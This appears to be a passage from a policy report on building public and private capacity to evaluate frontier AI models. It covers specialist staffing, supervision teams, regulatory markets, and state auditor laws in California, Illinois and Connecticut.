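A minister could add these sums up and announce £123.7 million for AI oversight, even though training a regulator's staff to use a chatbot doesn't help them find dangerous abilities in a new model. Legislators should ask for separate budget lines for frontier evaluation, for overseeing AI within a sector and for the regulator's own use of AI. Otherwise a regulator under pressure to approve products faster will probably spend flexible AI money on speeding up approvals.

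### The European AI Office

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers that the British and American evaluators lack. The AI Act allows the office to demand access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it, or to appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company that refuses access. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many worked on policy, research funding and promoting AI.

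The Commission buys some of the expertise from contractors. In 2025, it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help evaluating risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Hiring contractors can be faster than recruiting civil servants, and a government can end a contract if the work is poor. But much of what the specialists learn stays with the contractor, and the office still needs enough experts of its own to judge the contractors' work.

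### Finding and keeping specialists

A team's size depends on departures as well as hiring. An agency that hires ten specialists a year will settle at about 50 if a fifth of them leave each year, and at about 25 if two-fifths do. ABC News mentions departures from the American centre without giving a number. The Star reports that the head of the British institute's red team took the job instead of a tech job in San Francisco, but one person's choice is little evidence of how long specialists usually stay.

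Higher pay is the most direct way to keep people. In 2025, the ordinary federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in Washington, while METR advertises salaries starting at $286,000 for people who run its tests. IFP thinks the centre will need to pay senior researchers more than the federal maximum, which existing law allows for some scientific and senior posts.

It is less clear that better pay would cover its own cost. Suppose a centre has 40 specialists, two-fifths leave each year, and the centre loses half a year of work per departure while it recruits and trains a replacement. If higher pay halved the number of departures, the centre would gain four person-years of work a year, worth $1.4 million. Raising everyone's pay to the bottom of METR's range would cost about $3.6 million. To justify the other $2.2 million, the raises would have to improve the centre's work or keep people whose knowledge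 a new recruit could not pick up in six months.

A centre with little money could raise pay only for the specialists hardest to replace, such as the one person who understands its biological tests. This is cheaper but may annoy colleagues who do similar work for less. A cap on expert posts would also force the centre to ration the higher salaries, even if it could afford more.

Fixed-term appointments attract people who want to spend a few years in government without making a career of it. They also let an agency change its mix of skills as AI changes. The drawback is that staff will soon be looking for another job, often at a company the agency tests.

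New staff are also easier to dismiss. Hyperdimensional reports that on the first day of the Trump administration in 2025, the White House personnel office issued a memo suggesting that agencies consider firing probationary employees. These are mostly recent recruits, and they made up virtually the whole American institute. The office later clarified that it was not ordering dismissals, and the institute survived. If probation lasts a year and two-fifths of a team is replaced every year, about two-fifths of the team will always be on probation, which makes it easier for a new government to dismantle.

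Agencies can also borrow people. IFP lists temporary assignments from outside government and loans of staff from partner agencies, some at no cost to the centre. It considers these arrangements useful for the rest of a budget year but too piecemeal to sustain even a limited centre. An employer may also want a borrowed specialist back just when the work becomes urgent. Staff seconded from AI companies would have the most current knowledge but also the worst conflicts of interest, so an agency could have them build tests while keeping them away from evaluations of their employer and its competitors.

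Smaller regulators could share a pool of specialists. If ten regulators each need an expert for three months a year, a pool of three could cover them all unless they all ask at once, which they might well do after a major new model comes out. Pool members would also know less about hospitals or banks than a regulator's own staff, so they would need a partner inside each regulator.

IFP expects agencies with expertise in biological and nuclear weapons to help the American centre build tests for those dangers, and suggests that other agencies could buy evaluations from it. These sales would bring in money, but they could also lead the centre to prioritise whatever its paying customers wanted. A secure core budget would let it turn some of that work down.

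### Continuous supervision of one company

An agency could also assign a permanent team to each frontier company. Financial regulators already do this with the biggest banks. In 2014, the US Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. These teams read regular internal reports, met the company's managers and could demand more information when something looked wrong. The US nuclear regulator goes further and stations inspectors at power plants.

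AI companies use powerful models internally before releasing them, and may change a system after an evaluator has tested it. A government team that follows one company all year has a better chance of noticing either. It also learns how the company makes decisions and which employees to ask. Unlike the embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI, government supervisors would have a legal right to information, so they could continue their work without the company's goodwill.

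At IFP's cost per specialist, a team of 15 to 20 would cost about $5.3 million to $7 million a year. Supervising five frontier companies with one such team each would cost $26 million to $35 million a year, excluding computing costs. A centre with a $20 million budget could not afford this, but one with $100 million could, and would have most of its budget left for building and running tests. The arrangement is practical only because so few companies are at the frontier.

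The team doesn't have to be based in the company's offices. Bank supervisors do much of their work remotely, and an AI supervisor could review most documents and data the same way. Tests that need a model's weights are an exception, because running them on the company's premises would be safer than giving the government a copy that someone could steal.

The biggest risk is capture, because supervisors deal with the same people every day. Supervisors also have wide discretion and keep many of their findings confidential, so outsiders may not notice if supervision becomes too lenient.

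Bank regulators limit the risk that supervisors become too lenient by moving them between institutions, usually at least every five years, and by making them wait before they can join a bank they have supervised. Five years is a long time in AI, but if supervisors moved every year, the agency would lose much of the knowledge that justified a dedicated team. An agency could instead move part of each team every year and have a separate group examine one question, such as protection against theft of model weights, at all the companies at once. Comparing the results would show whether one team had become more lenient than the others. Congress or Parliament would also have to give the agency the right to obtain information from the companies.

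### Closeness to political leaders

In November, ABC News reported that officials at the American centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC cited two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House didn't respond to specific questions about the centre.

Some people welcome the change because it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The export-control decision supports their view, since technical staff at NIST had little influence over it and people close to the president had a great deal. An evaluator that finds a dangerous ability needs someone with the power to act on the finding, and an agency deep inside a large department may struggle to get a meeting with that person.

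Critics worry that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the AI industry. An evaluator that depends on a president's support may also avoid testing a favoured company too closely. An informal arrangement makes this harder to detect because outsiders can't tell who asked for a change. The critics have no proof that this has happened to any evaluation, but the removal of Burns and the halt to published reports make their concern reasonable.

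The administration removed Burns in April and stopped publication in June, months before anyone reported that the centre had an informal line to the White House. The centre's formal place inside NIST had not protected it. Moving it further from the president would therefore not be enough to make it independent, and ending the informal arrangement might not lead it to resume publishing reports.

Britain's institute is also close to political leaders. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 the government chose a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, its communications intelligence agency, as interim director. According to Transformer, the institute appears to have more influence across government than its American counterpart, and it was still publishing test results in December 2026. Closeness to political leaders evidently does not necessarily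 prevent open publication, but a future prime minister who disliked the institute's findings could put it under similar pressure.

Transformer reports that the House bill calls for a study of moving the centre out of NIST, and that some American lawmakers have considered the departments of Energy, State or War. NIST's parent, the Commerce Department, exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with reporting that a profitable product is dangerous. The Energy Department has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. A military department would probably be better at protecting secrets and less inclined to publish. Any move would disrupt a small team that has already had several directors in a year.

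Establishing the centre in law would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish, and the stability might help it recruit. The law could also set a minimum budget and a deadline for publishing results, with dangerous details removed. It could require the centre to send each full report to the president and the relevant committees in Congress on the same day, so that the centre has access to the president without the White House having sole control of the findings.

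## Creating licensed private evaluators by law

A government that can't recruit enough specialists can create a market for private ones. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield set out the best-known plan for this in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Hadfield is a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University. Clark later co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that such a market would regulate.

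### How a regulatory market works

Hadfield and Clark argue that legislators and officials lack the technical knowledge to write good rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves don't answer to the public. Their plan has five steps:

1. Government decides what outcome it wants, without prescribing how to achieve it. For self-driving cars, the target could be a maximum number of serious accidents per million miles.
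2. Private organisations apply for licences to act as regulators, and each has to convince government that its methods would meet the target.
3. Government requires AI companies to buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but lets them choose which one.
4. The private regulators compete for clients by looking for cheaper or less disruptive ways to meet the target.
5. Government keeps checking the results, and suspends or revokes the licence of a regulator that falls short.

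The plan depends on requiring companies to buy the services of a licensed regulator. If companies could go without one, they would avoid the strict regulators, and losing a licence would not hurt a regulator with no clients.

The plan suits self-driving cars better than frontier AI. Cars crash often enough for government to learn within a few years which regulator's clients are safer. The worst failures of frontier AI may happen once or never, so government would need a substitute target, such as the share of planted flaws that a regulator finds in blind tests. Choosing a good substitute takes much of the technical knowledge that the plan assumes government lacks.

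### When a licence works like a vigilant payment

An evaluator keeps its licence unless the government discovers serious failures in its work. A renewable licence is therefore a kind of vigilant incentive, except that the evaluator risks losing its future profits rather than a payment from the government.

Those profits have to be large. Suppose an evaluator has five clients, evaluates each once a year and needs a new licence every three years. By the earlier estimate, a proper evaluation costs $138,000 to $358,000 more than a document check, so an evaluator that does careless work for three years saves 15 times that difference. If government has a 50% chance of noticing and refusing renewal, careful work is worthwhile only if the evaluator expects its next licence to bring a profit of more than 30 times the difference. That is more than twice the difference, or $276,000 to $716,000, for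 each evaluation.

Price competition would probably prevent evaluators from earning that much. The harder they compete, the less a licence is worth and the less they have to fear from losing it.

More frequent reviews would help, because one careless year saves the evaluator only 5 cost gaps. If getting caught still costs it three years of profit, a profit of about 0.67 cost gaps per evaluation is enough. This assumes the government is as likely to notice one bad year as three, which is optimistic.

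Government could also issue fewer licences to make each one more profitable. But if every frontier company needs one of only three licensed organisations, officials will hesitate to shut one down. A ban on taking new clients or an order to refund fees would be easier to impose.

### What government should test itself

Some evaluations may be too important to leave to this market. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes from other industries to work out when a public body should do the auditing. They consider in turn the danger of the technology, the sensitivity of the information auditors need, and the cost of verifying a company's claims. All three are high for advanced AI.

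They conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially tests that require access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight could handle tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs, as well as governance and security audits, which are well established in other industries. For example, a private firm could check whether a developer follows its own security rules, while government specialists examine a model's internals for signs of hidden dangerous abilities.

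Stein and colleagues think that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of public staff for this, as it does for nuclear safety and the life sciences. The American centre probably has no more than about 33.

This division of labour is weakest for tests that use only inputs and outputs. These can be among the most expensive tests of a frontier system, so a private evaluator could save a lot of money by stopping early. Government would need to repeat a sample even if it left most of these tests to private firms.

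### California's two laws

American states have started to pass laws on private evaluators, though none has created a full regulatory market. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that California's governor signed two such laws on 9 September.

The first, SB 813, concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that the state designates as having the expertise to assess AI risks. The final text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending or ending it. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. Applicants must list the benchmarks and methods they plan to use.

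No company has to hire an IVO. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and any relevant changes to its funding, but it doesn't have to send them its assessments of particular systems.

Earlier drafts went further. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), one version would have given designations renewable three-year terms and developers of certified systems some protection in court. A later draft, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), would have created a commission to set safety standards. IVOs would then have judged whether AI systems went well beyond the legal minimum and achieved "demonstrable outcomes". The enacted law has none of these features, so it lacks the outcome targets that a regulatory market starts from.

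The second law, AB 1405, covers audits of the controls, processes and systems that a company needs to comply with state AI law. Under the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who sells or conducts such an audit from 1 January 2029 must first join a public registry. To register, auditors provide their contact details, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words and an account of the standards they apply, but they don't have to pass a test.

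Registered auditors can't audit their own work or negotiate for a job with a client during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would also have stopped them from joining the client for 12 months afterwards, but legislators dropped that rule. Each audit report has to state what the auditor couldn't examine and any important gaps in its evidence. The report goes to the client, and the law doesn't require anyone to send the state a copy.

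Registration could be expensive. According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025), the agency estimated that running an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees covered all of that and 100 auditors registered, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford this, but a small nonprofit might stay out. The final law lets the agency set fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme, so it could charge less.

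### The Illinois audit requirement

Illinois is the first state to require frontier AI companies to get audited. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year if they had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

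The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the act's rules on managing catastrophic risk. The main rule requires developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Since the developer writes the framework, much of this work is a governance audit, and an auditor could do most of it without testing a model.

The act can also be read more strictly. The same section forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so if a developer says that its model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, a conscientious auditor might want to test that claim. But the act exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and it entitles the auditor to "materials" without mentioning access to models. A developer could argue that its own test results are all the auditor needs.

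The developer publishes the audit report with redactions and sends the state a redacted copy. If officials ask for the report, the developer may still redact it. The act protects any unredacted reports and auditors' notes the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, though it gives the state no clear right to obtain them.

The table compares the three laws.

| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois |
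|---|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Nobody | Nobody, but anyone who needs a covered audit has to use a registered auditor from 2029 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 |
| Who selects | The company | The company | The company |
| Who pays | The company may pay market rates, whatever the result | The company may pay reasonable fees | The company may pay, whatever the result |
| What ends a designation | Failures of standards, honesty, independence, record-keeping, competence or cybersecurity, under procedures due by 2028 | Any violation of the law, after notice and a chance to fix or contest it | The state doesn't designate auditors |
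| Can the state re-examine the work? | The law gives it no specific power to | Only by investigating a report of misconduct | It sees a redacted report but has no specific power to repeat the audit |
| Does public money reach the evaluator? | No | No; auditors pay the state | No; developers pay the state's costs |

### Connecticut and Virginia

Connecticut is trying a voluntary version. Its broad AI law, SB 5, became law on 27 May (Hunton, *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law*, 2026). Under a pilot programme described in a Connecticut General Assembly summary (2026), the state's consumer protection department can approve up to five organisations to verify AI systems. Legislators also passed HB 5222, which replaces the pilot with a substantially similar one (Connecticut General Assembly, *Public Act No. 26-100*, 2026).

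A University of Connecticut institute will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent. The pilot will include at most five organisations, so the institute could give them all the same models with planted flaws and compare what they find. It would learn much less from counting the companies that signed up or asking how satisfied they were.

Virginia has only ordered a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* required a legislative commission to report by 1 November 2026 on whether a system of IVOs would be feasible. It had to consider whether anyone can measure AI risk well enough for such a system, what the system would cost the state, and, if it recommended IVOs, whether Virginia should license them.

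### Why a company would volunteer

When hiring an IVO is voluntary, companies need a reason to do it. Connecticut offers them a seal of approval and help in court. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the IVO model, describes this help as "evidentiary support" when someone sues a verified company.

The early California draft offered stronger protection. If a certified AI system injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. People who sue for negligence usually have to prove carelessness anyway, so the effect would have depended on how much evidence courts required to overcome that presumption.

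Legal protection can be worth far more to a company than an evaluation costs. If a developer expects to pay $10 million a year in damages and a certificate would cut that by a fifth, the certificate is worth $2 million a year. This gives the developer a reason to get a certificate, but it gives the evaluator no reason to be thorough. If every certificate provides the same protection, the developer will want whichever is cheapest and easiest to get.

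California's final law gives companies weaker legal protection but a better incentive to pay for thorough audits. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's chosen standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The injured person can argue that the audit was superficial, so a thorough one should protect the company more. Suppose a thorough audit would save the company $2 million in expected damages and a superficial one $500,000. The company would then pay up to $1.5 million extra for the thorough audit, which is several times the estimated difference in cost between the two.

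That depends on judges and juries being able to tell good audits from bad ones, often years later. AB 1405 should help them by requiring auditors to list what they couldn't examine. But a thorough audit may uncover a problem that the injured person's lawyers can use against the company, so a company that suspects something is wrong may prefer an auditor who won't find it.

The threat of lawsuits is also a poor deterrent to catastrophic risk, since a disaster could cause more damage than any company could pay for. A company that would go bankrupt with or without extra legal protection gains little from it.

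A seal has a similar weakness if it looks the same whichever evaluator awards it. Customers could reward better evaluators only if the seal named the evaluator and customers could look up its record.

### Why an evaluator would do good work

SB 813 could improve the quality of evaluations more than the other laws, depending on the rules the agency writes by 2028. The agency has to consider ending the designation of an IVO whose conduct casts reasonable doubt on its competence. Missing a single flaw shouldn't count as such conduct, but repeatedly missing flaws that most other evaluators find could. The agency could make blind tests part of the application and repeat them every year. It also has to review its criteria regularly, which would let it replace outdated tests.

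However, an IVO won't fear losing a designation that brings it no business. A voluntary scheme may have few clients in its first years, when evaluators are deciding whether to buy expensive tools.

SB 813 also bars IVOs from accepting terms, from any payer, that make a payment depend on the results of their assessment. This sensibly stops companies from paying extra for favorable results, but it seems to rule out a government bounty too. A vigilant payment might be allowed, since it depends on whether the assessment was sound and not on what it concluded. California would be wise to clarify the wording before making any such payments. The Illinois act restricts only payments from developers, so the state would be free to make either kind of payment.

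AB 1405 mainly discourages dishonesty. An auditor that loses its registration can't sell covered audits in California, which is a severe penalty for a specialist firm. But investigations start with a report of misconduct, so careless work that nobody notices won't be investigated. The auditor's own employees are the most likely to notice, and the law protects them if they report violations to the state.

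Licensed accountants can instead satisfy the law's independence and reporting rules by following their own professional standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. Those standards require accountants to be competent, but the board has no record of judging whether someone has tested an AI model properly.

Illinois does the most to create customers for evaluators but the least to ensure that the evaluators are good. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations. The auditor must sign the report and name everyone who worked on it, but the act sets no penalty for doing a poor job, and the auditor has no licence that the state could revoke. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, so officials could discover that a developer with a clean audit had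 a serious incident soon afterwards, but they could do little to the auditor under this act.

The California and Illinois laws would work better together. Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence". If its attorney general treated a California designation as good evidence of competence, the designation would bring in paying clients every year, and losing it would hurt an auditor's business. Neither law provides for this, but neither seems to prevent it. The market would still be very small, because only a handful of developers are large enough to need the audit.

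Suitable auditors may be hard to find at first. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence that the act requires. The law firm advises developers to start looking now. While evaluators are scarce, they can be strict because their clients have few alternatives. They will lose this freedom as more firms enter the market, unless the states have found a way to tell good auditors from bad ones by then.

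### Supporters and opponents

Fathom, which is funded by philanthropists and takes no corporate donations, sponsored SB 813 and campaigned for the Connecticut pilot. It argues that government lacks the technical skill to oversee AI and that expert organisations can keep up with the technology better than legislation can. Hadfield also praised the Connecticut bill as a working version of a system in which government sets safety outcomes and licensed experts verify them. But the pilot is voluntary, whereas her own proposal relies on companies having to buy oversight.

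The Alliance for Secure AI made a similar argument to California's legislators in favour of SB 813, which privacy and parents' groups also supported. It warned that technical rules written into a statute could be obsolete before they took effect. That is a good reason to let experts update the tests, but it doesn't explain why those experts should work for private firms instead of a government agency, which can also update its tests without a new law.

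OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in a June essay. He called for qualified third parties to test powerful models for risks involving hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and for government to block or reverse the release of models that failed. Anthropic's accompanying proposal would give evaluators access to a developer's most capable models and let them publish disagreements with the developer's risk report. Anthropic also suggests licensing evaluators and paying them from government or pooled funds. No state law yet does any of this for frontier evaluators, apart from California's plan to designate them.

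Amodei's model is the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft but lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the certification work. Congressional investigators criticised that arrangement after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people. This makes the comparison less reassuring, because testing before release protects the public only if testers can reject a product without hurting their own interests.

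Large developers may also support mandatory evaluation because they can easily afford it. The highest estimate above for a vigilant payment, $573,000, is about 0.1% of the revenue at which the Illinois requirement begins. Being able to afford evaluation doesn't make the developers' arguments wrong, and it makes cost a weak objection to the requirement.

The trade association TechNet, which opposed the California bills, objected that states were inventing incompatible standards, and pointed to Connecticut's pilot and a bill in Ohio. California's final law partly addresses this by directing the agency to align its criteria with existing standards and accept audits done for similar purposes elsewhere. A developer may still pay for several slightly different document checks and have little money or patience left for one good test.

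The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that a seven-member commission could know enough to set standards for every use of AI. Legislators removed the commission, and the agency will instead consult working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This brings in more expertise but also gives companies a say in the criteria for their own evaluators.

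The chamber and several technology associations also called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent". This argument is partly circular, because few firms will train auditors before anyone has to hire them. The opponents also said that auditors should face legal and reputational consequences for misconduct or negligence, which the final laws mostly lack. AB 1405 punishes violations of its own rules, but none of the three laws in the table sets a specific penalty for an auditor that negligently misses a danger.

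An obvious objection to early versions of SB 813 was that companies could buy protection against lawsuits by people they had injured. Legislators mostly resolved this objection by removing the presumption of reasonable care, but they also removed the main reason for a company to volunteer for evaluation.

### Federal proposals

The draft Great American AI Act, which would also give the federal centre $100 million a year, is the closest thing to a regulatory market in American legislation. According to the Assembly committee, the centre would license IVOs, and large frontier developers would have to hire one twice a year. The IVO would see unredacted documents, interview staff, and judge whether the developer's safety framework was adequate and whether the developer had followed it. The centre would review the results and could suspend or revoke an IVO's licence.

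This would combine the customers that Illinois creates with a licence that an evaluator could lose. But to revoke licences fairly, the centre would need to recognise bad work, so it would have to repeat some of the tests itself. Its present staff would struggle to do that while also testing new models.

The draft would also override many state AI laws. It is unlikely to pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, when its supporters would have to start again. The Illinois audits and California's designations are not due until 2028, so if Congress overrides state laws before then without creating its own evaluators, it could end these schemes before anyone learns whether they work.

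Illinois can avoid duplication without a federal override by letting developers comply with a federal rule instead of its own law, if the rule has equivalent standards, including independent audits. Latham & Watkins mentions a June executive order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. That review wouldn't qualify because it is voluntary, and Illinois accepts only federal rules that require an audit.
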